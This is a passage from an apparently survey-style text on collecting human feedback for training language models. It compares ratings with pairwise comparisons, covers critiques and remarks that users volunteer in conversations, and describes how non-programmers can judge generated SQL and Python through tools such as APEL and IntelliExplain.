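Bansal and colleagues ran what appears to be the first systematic test of both methods on a language model. They took 500 pairs of answers by Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and recruited 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirteen workers rated single answers from 1 to 7 and the other thirteen compared pairs, with "equal" as a permitted reply. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three. They then turned the ratings into pairs and checked whether the two methods gave the same result:

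| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie in both | 40.6% |
| Tie in the ratings, a winner in the comparison | 27.5% |
| A winner in the ratings, tie in the comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ratings and choices between two answers disagreed on 59% of pairs. The paper's text gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that did the same tasks, but its tables swap the two figures. In most of the disagreements, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. When both produced a winner, it was the same answer about two thirds of the time.

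Even so, agreement between the methods was poor. About 33% of the pairs would have matched by chance, given how often each method produced ties and winners.

To test whether the choice of method affects a trained model, the researchers also trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model, again using both ratings and comparisons.

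When people evaluated answers by comparing them, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings and to 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers instead, the model trained on ratings gave the larger gain, 5 points against 4.3. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation method favours the reward model trained on the same kind of feedback.

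The evidence for comparisons is stronger than the evidence for ratings. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, so the 0.7-point advantage under ratings could easily be chance. Follow-up tests with a different reward model showed a clearer reversal, but GPT-3.5 judged the responses. GPT-3.5 had also supplied all the training labels, because human labels were too expensive to collect in bulk. The experiment therefore shows how people judge models trained on GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons, and models trained on human feedback might behave differently.

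### Why the two methods disagree

One possible explanation comes from research on gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between two bets and also to put a price on each. For example, one bet might offer a 90% chance of winning $10 and the other a 10% chance of winning $90, so both are worth $9 on average. Given such a pair, many people choose the bet they are more likely to win but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. Psychologists call this preference reversal. A common explanation is that people focus more on the size of the prize when they set a price, because both are amounts of money.

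Similarly, a person who rates an answer alone may check it against the instructions, while a person who sees two answers may notice how they differ. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, the prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question and neither answer contained a blank. Raters gave the shorter answer a 4 and the longer one a 2, mostly because of the instructions each answer had broken. But two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the longer one, and one of those two called the shorter one "kind of boring".

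Such examples are hard to generalise from. The paper's abstract suggests that people rate dense answers higher but favour accuracy in comparisons. In this example, the denser answer instead won the comparison and received lower ratings.

A simpler explanation for part of the disagreement is that rating scales are coarse. Two answers can both deserve a 6 even if one is slightly better, which could account for many of the 27.5% of pairs that tied only in the ratings. Coarseness cannot explain the pairs where the ratings favored one answer and the direct choice favored the other.

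Inattention and ordinary differences of opinion could explain the disagreements between ratings and comparisons. Lichtenstein and Slovic observed the same people choosing and pricing, whereas different workers rated and compared Alpaca's answers. The two groups might have disagreed even if both had used the same method. One worker's rating differed from the rounded average of three others by about 1.1 points. When the answer with the higher rating lost the comparison, the average gap between the two answers' ratings was only 1.3 points, so small errors could have reversed many of these results.

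Another test in the paper suggests that the form of the reply is not the main cause. Workers rated both answers in a pair side by side, and these ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of pairs. Both sets were ratings, so the disagreement must come from seeing the answers together, from differences between workers or from error. A second round of separate ratings would have helped to distinguish these causes, but the paper reports none.

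NVIDIA's annotators were far more consistent. They rated both answers and then compared them, and the strength of their preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Ratings and comparisons therefore probably don't always conflict, though annotators who have just given one answer a 4 and the other a 3 are unlikely to then prefer the one they rated lower.

Random error alone would not explain why models trained on comparisons did especially well when people compared answers, because random errors in the training labels should make a reward model worse whether people rate answers or compare them. The two methods therefore probably measure slightly different things, but the 59% figure greatly overstates the difference.

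### Collecting both

Newer datasets often combine the two methods, or ask annotators how strongly they prefer the better answer. NVIDIA's form had six levels of preference, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". *HelpSteer2-Preference* tested several ways of using this information. The most successful multiplied the usual loss by the strength of the preference, m:

$$L = -m \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

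Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so one "much better" rating counts as much as three "slightly better" ratings. Another version required a larger gap between the rewards when the preference was stronger, but it did no better than one that ignored strength.

The researchers trained each reward model on judgments of the same answers and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts with a known better answer to each:

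| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons without strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons with strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with strength | 93.7 |

Ratings and graded comparisons did about equally well, and combining them did slightly better than either alone. All the differences are small, and the annotators had more instruction and quality control than ordinary users get. The test is still fairer than the earlier ones because both methods used the same prompts and answers. It suggests that discarding the strength of a preference does more harm than choosing the less effective method.

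Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Benefits of Diversity* with SCoRa, a statistical model that learns from both ratings and comparisons. They identify a realistic setting where ordering the best items correctly is critical and using both kinds of feedback works better than using either alone.

However, asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer brings back the problem that people use scales differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger NVIDIA dataset with more than 40,000 comparisons, many of them by specialists. Annotators from one contractor mostly chose "better", while those from a second contractor, which handled the multilingual prompts, gave many more slight preferences. The researchers suspect that the contractors trained people differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been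 easier and the answers more alike. If the training was the cause, multiplying the loss by the preference strength m would give the first contractor's judgments more weight for no good reason.

The strength of a preference also matters less for some purposes, such as ranking models. For the evaluations in *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, annotators score each answer from 1 to 5 and then choose among five levels of preference, including a tie. The developers count strong and slight preferences equally when calculating win rates, because using the full scale did not change the ranking of the models. They keep the extra levels because these help annotators feel confident in their choices.

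Other researchers try to measure how strongly people prefer an answer without asking for a number. *ResponseRank* (2025) infers this from implicit signals. It also describes an earlier method, DistQ, which shows people two pairs of answers, asks which pair is easier to tell apart, and then has them judge that pair. This avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently, but they have to read four answers to judge one pair.

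## What do users say in their own words, and can a model learn from it?

When the shop owner writes "Anna registered in spring and she isn't on the list", she gives the developer a clue that a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or star rating couldn't. The training methods described so far use ratings or choices between two answers, so developers have to turn her sentence into a better answer, a score or some other target before they can train on it.

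Developers get natural-language feedback either by asking people to critique an answer or by searching ordinary conversations for remarks that users made in passing, usually because they wanted a better answer. Requested critiques tend to be longer and are easy to find. Volunteered remarks are short and scattered through chat logs, but users write huge numbers of them.

### Critiques that developers ask for

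*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes the self-feeding chatbot, an early system that asked users for feedback. The chatbot made small talk and estimated from the conversation how satisfied the user was. If the user seemed satisfied, their message became a training example of what a person might say at that point. If the user seemed dissatisfied, the chatbot asked what it should have said and was later trained on the answer.

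The chatbot asks for feedback only when it suspects a mistake, which spares satisfied users an interruption, but it never asks about mistakes it fails to detect. The method also relies on users knowing the right reply. Almost anyone can supply a better line of small talk, but the shop owner can't write the query she should have received.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, asked people for a critique and left the rewriting to the model. In their method, later called Imitation learning from Language Feedback, the model reads its first answer and the critique, then writes many refinements. An automatic similarity measure picks the refinement that best matches the critique. Developers then fine-tune the model to give that refinement in reply to the original prompt, without the critique. With only 100 critiques, the researchers trained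 a version of GPT-3 to write summaries of roughly human quality. Only their largest models, with 175 billion parameters, could use critiques accurately.

Each critique in that method improves one answer. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) try to make each critique more useful by using it to teach a grader, which then serves as the reward model. In their main experiment, a small model, Qwen3-8B, learns to write short stories, and another copy of it is the grader. Claude Opus 4.1, a much larger model, stands in for a human expert. It reads a story, discusses its merits at length and gives it a score out of 100.

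Training alternates between two stages. In one, reinforcement learning trains the story writer on the grader's scores. This works until the writer learns to produce stories that the grader overrates. The grader's scores then rise while the expert's fall, which researchers call over-optimisation. In the other stage, the expert critiques a fresh batch of stories and the developers use the critiques to correct the grader.

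Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points but took on the order of 100,000 judgments. An uncorrected grader achieved 8% of that gain. Adding a rubric based on critiques to the grader's instructions achieved up to 35%, with about 3,000 expert judgments. Fine-tuning the grader on the critiques achieved about 80% of the gain with as few as one-twentieth of the judgments used in direct training, and the full gain with a third of them. In a second experiment, on research plans, fine-tuning the grader again achieved the full gain, but changing its instructions did no better than leaving it uncorrected.

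Ye and Benton also tested whether the written critiques mattered. A grader trained only on the expert's scores was over-optimised within 200 training steps of every correction, even though it had as much data as the most successful version. Another grader, trained only on critiques, did as well as one trained on both. This is good evidence that a detailed critique contains information that a score leaves out. It is much weaker evidence about non-experts, because the critic was a powerful language model that wrote long reviews. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice.

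### Remarks that users volunteer

Most people who talk to a chatbot never write a review of its answer, but many tell it that something is wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such remarks in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations that had more than one user message. After removing those that were offensive or not in English, 223 remained. In 77 of them, the researcher found a total of 101 remarks about the model's previous answer and sorted them into five categories. The examples here are the shop owner's:

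| Category | Example | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "I need everyone who hasn't bought anything since July." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Does this include people who never ordered?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, people who never ordered should be on the list too." | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "This list is wrong." | 13 |
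| Gives positive feedback | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |

A rephrased request can be the hardest kind of feedback to spot because it doesn't mention the earlier answer, so only someone who has read the whole conversation would recognize it. A request for clarification is a milder complaint than the others, since the answer may have been right but incomplete.

Users criticised about ten times as often as they praised. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest this is because a correction may get the user a better answer, while thanks get her nothing. Unlike corrections, the thumbs ratings and forms described in earlier sections mainly benefit the company.

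Estimates of how common these remarks are depend on how each study separates complaints from new requests. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users tried again with some feedback in about 27% of messages, repeated the request unchanged in 5% and expressed satisfaction in 1%. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages contained feedback of the first kind. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages, which suggests that they used a much broader definition of feedback.

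Language models have trouble with this boundary too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the model Mixtral their five categories and asked it to find the remarks. It flagged 134 passages, 58 of which matched the researchers' labels, and missed another 43 remarks that they had labelled. Some of its errors were debatable. After a chatbot had described how it worked, one user asked "Can I make you on my own computer?", which Mixtral labelled as a request for clarification and the researchers labelled as a new question. When the researchers removed the categories and asked for signs of satisfaction, Mixtral returned 693 passages and none matched. Liu and colleagues later used a newer model with better instructions on fully labelled conversations, but it found only 36% of the remarks.

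Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral to collect about 174,000 remarks that looked like feedback from 115,000 conversations. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with no previous chat training, on some 8,400 answers that users had apparently praised. A human judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original's in 77% of cases. However, much of that gain did not depend on the praise. GPT-4 preferred a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen chats to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised answers. Adding complaints through KTO raised the figure to 79%.

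Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average and, in the LMSYS conversations, the worst written. When the researchers read examples, they saw users congratulating models for answering harmful requests that the models should have refused. A developer who trained on every thank-you would reward those answers, as well as some for which users were only being polite.

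### Corrections for everyone and wishes of one user

A sincere complaint can still be a poor basis for training a model. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe, gets one with cheese and replies that it should be vegan. If a developer trains the model to answer the original request with a vegan recipe, everyone who asks for pasta may get one. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives this example and uses a language model to classify whether each complaint in a set of real conversations should apply to anyone with the same question. The model classified only 47.9% of the complaints as applying to everyone. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86%.

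The half that concerns one user's wishes is so large because people rarely state everything they want in advance. The pasta cook may not have thought to mention her diet until she saw the cheese. Her reply looks like a correction, but it completes her request. Remarks such as "make it shorter" also fall into this half, because other people may want the opposite. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred detailed ones. Training on every request for a shorter answer would give the larger group, who prefer detail, worse answers.

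The division can be hard to apply. The shop owner's request didn't make clear whether to include people who never ordered, so asking for them could be a correction or a personal wish. "Put the newest customers first" is more clearly a personal preference. A developer could still learn something general from personal remarks, such as that a model should ask about diet before suggesting a recipe, but none of the methods below trains a model to ask.

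### How a remark changes a model

Jin and colleagues turn users' remarks into preference pairs. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, finds messages in which users retry a request and give feedback. A model uses that feedback to rewrite its unsatisfactory answer. The method then treats the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one.

The model also receives a persona, a short summary of the user's preferences based on her past conversations, so that it doesn't apply one person's wishes to everyone. For example, it can favor vegan recipes only for users who prefer them. Training uses DPO, but the probability of each answer depends on the persona as well as the prompt. In a version for requests without any remark, the model writes 64 answers and a reward model picks the best and the worst for that persona.

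The pairs don't fully match the original conversations. Jin and colleagues didn't want to train on ChatGPT's answers, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama-3.1-8B, the model they were training, write new answers to fit around them. A user's complaint was therefore about ChatGPT's answer, and the replacement may not contain the same fault.

Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, measure how the probability of each word in the model's original answer changes when the user's next message is added to the input. They then train the model to reproduce the changed probabilities without the message, so no new answer has to be written.

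Suppose the faulty query contains "INNER JOIN", the SQL command that drops customers without orders, instead of "LEFT JOIN", which would have kept them. At that point in the answer, the model might have given "LEFT" a probability of 30% and "INNER" 70%. With the shop owner's correction in its input, it might give "LEFT" 90% and "INNER" 10%. Training moves the model towards the second pair of probabilities, making it more likely to write "LEFT JOIN" in response to similar requests. If the model doesn't understand the correction, the probabilities hardly change and it learns little.

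This still leaves the vegan problem, because one message can contain a correction, a preference and a new request. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into separate points and train on them differently. They call the method selective self-learning. Let V(x) be the set of all fully valid answers to request x, and V(x; c) the valid answers that also satisfy point c of the user's remark. A point is then one of three things:

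$$\text{Fix: } V(x;c) = V(x) \qquad \text{Spec: } \emptyset \neq V(x;c) \subsetneq V(x) \qquad \text{Null: anything else}$$

A Fix is a requirement that every valid answer must meet, such as including customers who never ordered. A Spec is an optional refinement that only some valid answers have, such as sorting the list by date. A Null gives no usable information about the original request, for instance when the user has moved on to asking for an email to go with her discount code.

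Fixes change the model's default behaviour. For this, Li and colleagues adapt the rereading method and minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_t^{G}\,\|\,p_t^{H}\big) + \lambda_B\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_t^{G}\,\|\,p_t^{B}\big)\Big]$$

over all answers that drew a Fix. T is the number of tokens in the answer, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the section on thumbs. At token t, p^G is the set of probabilities from the model in training, p^H comes from the original model after reading the Fix, and p^B comes from the original model without it. The first term pulls the model towards what it would have written in hindsight. The second, with weight λ_B, holds it near its old behaviour so that one complaint doesn't change unrelated habits. In the SQL example, with λ_B at 1, the loss is lowest when "LEFT" has a probability of about 66%, between the original 30%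 and the 90% after the correction.

Specs go to a separate add-on, the Specialist, which never changes the default. It checks whether a new request calls for a refinement that the model's draft answer lacks. If so, it writes guidance and the model revises the draft once. For the pasta request, a well-trained Specialist would suggest a vegan version only when something in the conversation calls for it.

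Li and colleagues report strong results on two benchmarks, though one of them, MemoryBench, contains simulated feedback. The method depends heavily on the original model, which splits the messages, labels the Fixes and supplies the hindsight. If the model wrongly treats being vegan as a requirement for every pasta recipe, that mistake becomes part of the default behaviour.

### Do these remarks improve a model?

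Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints is useful for training. They took prompts whose original answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, write two kinds of new answers, one using the old answer and the complaint and the other using only the prompt. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 answers of each kind.

They evaluated the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short two-turn questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer, harder and taken from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers. With training prompts from WildChat, the scores were:

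| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| From scratch, random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| From scratch, prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| With the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Users' complaints improved results on MT-Bench but worsened them on WildBench. On WildBench, Vicuna did worse than before any training. Mistral improved a great deal, but only because it was learning from a stronger model, and it would have improved much more if that model had not seen the complaints. When the training prompts came from LMSYS, complaints again worsened results on WildBench and helped less on MT-Bench, where only Vicuna benefited.

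Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users state their requests more fully, so a model that has learned to guess unspoken wishes may follow instructions less closely. The vegan recipe shows how this could happen. The researchers trained on complaints of every kind, and if half were personal, many training answers contained something the prompt didn't ask for.

In a separate test, a reward model directly compared new answers written with the complaint to new answers written without it. The answers written with the complaint won 19% of the time when the model was given only the original request and 48% when it was also given the complaint, so even then they did no better than the others.

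### The case that judges miss corrections

In their 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such results underrate the feedback because the models that judge the answers often miss what the feedback fixed. To test this on errors whose location they knew, they took 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then planted a different kind of error in each of four copies of every answer. It reversed cause and effect, removed an essential detail, swapped a name or number for a wrong one, or inverted a logical condition. People checked 64 of the 2,000 altered answers and found that 92% were clearly wrong.

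Gemini also wrote a short complaint about each error in the style of a hurried user. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash again) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised every faulty answer, once with the complaint and once without. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether the error was gone. The researchers repeated the procedure on 1,000 real complaints from the ShareLM collection, keeping only those that their filter classified as relevant to everyone.

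| Errors resolved | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |

The paper gives two sets of figures for the small model on planted errors. Its main discussion of the results has 42.7% without the complaint and 77.9% with it, while its tables have 49.2% and 80.8%. The higher pair is probably right, because it matches the averages of the rates the tables list for each type of error. In both sets, the complaint improved the small model's results by more than 30 percentage points.

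The complaints in this comparison included the fix, as in "You put < instead of >". The researchers also tried two vaguer kinds of complaint on 400 examples each. One kind pointed to the problem without giving the fix ("Check your if statement"), and the other indicated only that the answer was wrong ("Nope").

| What the complaint conveys | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no complaint) | 86.3% | 49.2% |
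| An error exists | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the error is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even "Nope" helped the small model by 10 points. This is encouraging for non-experts, who can often tell that something is wrong without knowing why. The benefit is less certain for the large model. In the appendix, which gives different figures for it, the large model fixed 80% of reversed causes and effects after a bare "wrong", compared with 85% after no complaint. With 100 examples of each kind, that drop could be chance. The comparison may also understate the value of a bare complaint, since the researchers asked for a revision in every case. In a real conversation, nothing prompts a model to revise its answer if the user doesn't complain.

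Don-Yehiya and colleagues then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the original request and both revisions, without the complaint, and asked which revision was better. Across all planted errors, Gemini chose the revision the large model made without feedback 38% of the time and the one it made with feedback 27% of the time, and called the rest ties. The large model usually fixed the error both times, so choosing the revision made without feedback is not necessarily a mistake.

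The cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem are more informative, because the judge should always choose that revision. On planted errors, it did so for 81% of the small model's revisions but only 55% of the large model's. On real complaints, it did so for 54% of the small model's revisions and 34% of the large model's, which is worse than chance.

The judge could usually see the errors when little else differed. It picked the original answer over a nearly identical faulty copy at least 96% of the time. Revisions change many things at once, and those written without feedback contained more improvements to tone and layout, which may have distracted the judge from the remaining error. Judges also did worse on problems they could not solve themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it was right 88% of the time on errors it had been able to fix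 alone and 72% on those it had fixed only with feedback.

Using a language model to measure the value of feedback has a serious flaw. If users have information that the model they are giving feedback on lacks, a judge model with similar gaps will tend to miss it.

However, the real-data figures of 34% and 54% are less reliable than the ones for planted errors, because they depend on the checking model having correctly identified which revisions fixed the problem. On a scale where chance gives 0, its agreement with a human was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. The judge may therefore have been right in some of the cases counted as its mistakes. Many real complaints don't say what the right answer is, so even a careful checker can't always tell whether a revision is correct. The researchers tried to have people compare the revisions, but the length and range of subjects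 made this too difficult.

The planted errors are better measured but more artificial. Each answer had one error, and the model that wrote the complaint had exact information about that error. Real users misdiagnose problems, complain about several things at once or object to correct answers. The checker also looked for the same fix that the complaint described, which favours a model that has just read the complaint.

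Don-Yehiya and colleagues also did no training in their experiments. They expect their findings to hold for training too, but they haven't shown it, and a model that can use a complaint to repair one answer won't necessarily answer the next person better. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 scored the WildBench answers and may have missed some improvements, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 20-point gap between Mistral trained with complaints and Mistral trained without them.

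Jin and colleagues trained on remarks, and their results suggest that remarks help more with individual users' preferences than with general performance. They held back the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users and asked a judge model whether those users would prefer Llama's answers or ChatGPT's. Llama's win rate rose from 31% to 55% after training on rewrites guided by remarks. Training on rewrites made without remarks raised it to 47%, about two thirds of that gain. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with no information about individual users, the two methods scored 51 and 50. Without a reward model to filter out bad rewrites, training on remarks gained only 2.5 points on the test with individual users.

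Feedback from simulated users who pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong raised Llama's average on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. That feedback came from human labels of each step, so it was far more accurate than what most people could offer about a solution they don't understand.

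## How can people who do not program give feedback on code?

People can disagree about whether a summary or a recipe is good, but a computer can often check code by running it. The shop owner can't write a query or read the one she receives, but if she supplied three invented customers and the list she expects the query to return, a computer could test any query the assistant wrote without further human judgment.

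### Reading code is hard even for developers

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, asked 18 software developers, nearly all with more than two years of experience, to choose the better of two programs. Three developers judged each of the 1,364 pairs, and the majority decided. For most pairs, the researchers already knew which program was better because they had run tests, counted processor instructions or used a security scanner.

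Each pair took about eight minutes per developer, or 23.4 person-minutes in total, so the whole set would take more than 500 hours. The developers still left between 15.1% and 40.3% of the tasks unsolved, although none reported low confidence in their judgments of correctness, speed or security.

Developers tended to be more accurate than language models at judging which program was correct, but less accurate at judging which was faster or more secure. This is plausible because a developer can often trace what a short program returns, while a security hole may not affect the result. The shop owner sees only the result, so she is even less likely to notice that a program is slow or insecure.

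The researchers removed comments from most of the code because model-written comments can make faulty code sound right. The comments may be the only part that someone who can't program can read.

### Choosing the right result

Zhong and colleagues had students pick the correct result for a tiny database without seeing any code. Their system, APEL, then identifies which query each choice supports.

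The researchers generated candidate queries for APEL with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, which produced up to 4,000 for each question. They merged queries that gave identical results on 1,000 random databases and kept the 16 most common groups. The more often Codex had written a query, the higher its starting probability of being correct.

Suppose the shop owner's request produces three candidates. The faulty query starts at 60% and the complete query at 30%. A third query, at 10%, wrongly lists anyone who has ever placed an order more than 90 days ago, even if they also bought something last week. APEL now has to find a database on which these queries give different results. It measures how useful a database i would be by its expected information gain:

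$$\text{IG}(i) = H(p) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(p_r)\big], \qquad H(p) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

Here p(s) is the current probability that query s is correct, and p_r is the set of probabilities after the person gives reply r. The entropy H measures uncertainty in bits. It is zero when one query is certain to be correct and about 1.3 bits for the three candidates at the start.

In the invented databases below, Anna has never ordered, Ben's only order was 200 days ago, and Carla ordered 200 days ago and again last week. The gains are calculated by assuming, as the researchers did at first, that people answer correctly 70% of the time and otherwise guess.

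| Customers in the database | Faulty query | Complete query | Third query | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ben | Ben | Ben | 0 bits |
| Ben, Carla | Ben | Ben | Ben, Carla | 0.18 bits |
| Anna, Ben, Carla | Ben | Anna, Ben | Ben, Carla | 0.58 bits |

The last database is the most useful because every query gives a different result. The shop owner sees the three customers and their orders, and chooses one of the three lists or "none of the above". She no longer has to notice that Anna is missing from a list of hundreds.

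Her choice changes the probabilities through Bayes' theorem:

$$p(s \mid r) \propto p(s)\,p(r \mid s(i))$$

where s(i) is the result of running query s on database i. With four options, someone who guesses 30% of the time picks the right one with a probability of 77.5% and each of the others with a probability of 7.5%. If the shop owner picks "Anna, Ben", the complete query rises from 30% to 82% and the faulty one falls from 60% to 16%. APEL asks each person up to three questions but stops once a query passes 90%. A second correct answer to an equally useful question would bring the complete query to 98%.

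Mistakes that agree with the model's first guess are the most dangerous. If she carelessly picked "Ben", the faulty query would jump to 94% and her session would end. Other people's answers could still correct the mistake. In the study, an average of 2.5 students judged each question.

APEL can't try every possible database, so it uses a search method called "fuzz-then-drop". It generates many large random databases and keeps the one with the highest expected information gain. It then repeatedly deletes a random 5% of the records. If a deletion makes the database less informative, it tries up to 20 different deletions and keeps the best. After three searches, it chooses the most informative database with no more than 30 records.

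In a simulation with an annotator who never made mistakes, APEL found the right query 91% of the time. It asked up to three questions per request, using small databases that contained about 10 records in total. Asking one question about the original sample databases found the right query 86% of the time, but those databases had 33,295 records on average, far too many for a person to work through.

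### How accurate the students' labels were

The real students picked the right option 72% of the time. Combining their answers with Codex's starting probabilities gave these results on 240 questions from Spider, the collection that database experts had labelled:

| Difficulty | Codex's first choice | Students using APEL | Spider's experts | Correct query among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
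| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

This is good evidence that people who can't read SQL can improve on a model's choice of query. The tie with the experts is harder to interpret. The experts had no candidates to choose from, and some of their errors were partly a matter of convention, because Spider's creators preferred short, plausible queries to suit the weak models of the time. Two of the APEL researchers also built the answer key by using APEL themselves, replacing 61 of Spider's queries where they thought their own answer was clearly better. Spider's corresponding author agreed with the changes, but an answer key made this way is likely to miss errors that APEL's questions don't expose.

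The students took two to four minutes per question, or about 5 to 10 person-minutes across all the students who judged it. The developers spent more than twice that on each pair of programs, but the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

APEL can't find a correct query when every candidate is wrong, which was the case for 12% of the questions. If all 16 queries dropped customers without orders, the shop owner could answer "none of the above", but that wouldn't produce a correct query. APEL also can't distinguish a fast query from a slow one when both return the same result. Zhong and colleagues did not train a model on the students' labels or check whether they cost less than expert labels.

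### Explaining the code in plain words

A chat assistant usually writes one program and leaves the user to say what is wrong with it. In *INTELLIEXPLAIN*, Yan, LaToza and Yao (2024) studied how well students with little or no programming experience could do this. Ten students used GPT-3.5 as an ordinary chatbot, and ten others used the researchers' system, IntelliExplain, also based on GPT-3.5. Each student had up to five minutes for each of ten SQL and ten Python tasks, all of which GPT-3.5 had initially got wrong.

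Of the 20 students, 18 had no experience with SQL, but 19 had taken an introductory Python course. The SQL results therefore come mostly from people who couldn't read the code, and the Python results mostly from beginners.

In more than 85% of conversations with the ordinary chatbot, students asked for a complete explanation of the code. The explanations were long and contained terms such as "JOIN" that many students didn't know. Some students asked the chatbot to work through an example, but GPT-3.5 sometimes invented a result that matched the expected one, which made faulty code look correct.

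IntelliExplain instead turns an SQL query back into a question, worded as much like the user's own as possible. The user compares the two questions and types a correction if they differ. For Python, the system briefly describes how the program works and shows the results of running it. The model then revises the code, and the process repeats until the user is satisfied or gives up.

The success rate rose from 10% to 22% for SQL and from 26% to 52% for Python, and students spent less time on each task. The SQL improvement would not be statistically significant in a test that also allowed for the system making things worse. The Python tasks came with tests and expected results, which a user would normally have to supply. Seven of the ten IntelliExplain users first checked whether the code passed these tests and turned to the explanation if it didn't.

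The researchers also sorted the students' feedback by type and checked whether it was accurate:

| Feedback | SQL, chatbot | Python, chatbot | SQL, IntelliExplain | Python, IntelliExplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Points out an error and how to fix it** | | | | |
| Accurate | 43% | 43% | 62% | 75% |
| Successful when accurate | 60% | 94% | 81% | 89% |
| **Rephrases the request** | | | | |
| Accurate | 0% | 33% | 41% | 50% |
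| Successful when accurate | none accurate | 100% | 57% | 100% |
| **Explains how to solve the task step by step** | | | | |
| Accurate | not used | not used | 0% | 36% |
| Successful when accurate | not used | not used | none accurate | 50% |
| **Gives an input and the expected result** | | | | |
| Successful | 0% | 13% | not used | not used |
| **Returns the code and asks the model to debug it** | | | | |
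| Successful | 11% | 30% | not used | not used |

Students mostly pointed out errors, and with the ordinary chatbot they were wrong more than half the time. When they were right, the model could usually repair the code, so the main obstacle was finding the error. The 100% figures for rephrased Python requests are based on very few cases, with only one accurate rephrasing for the chatbot.

Feedback in the form of example inputs and their expected results was surprisingly unhelpful, given how well similar feedback had worked in Zhong and colleagues' system, APEL. The likely reason is that APEL uses each answer to choose among finished queries, while GPT-3.5 had to work out from the example how to repair the code. Newer models may be better at this. GPT-4 solved 5 of the 20 original tasks without any feedback, but the researchers tested IntelliExplain with GPT-4 on only one person.

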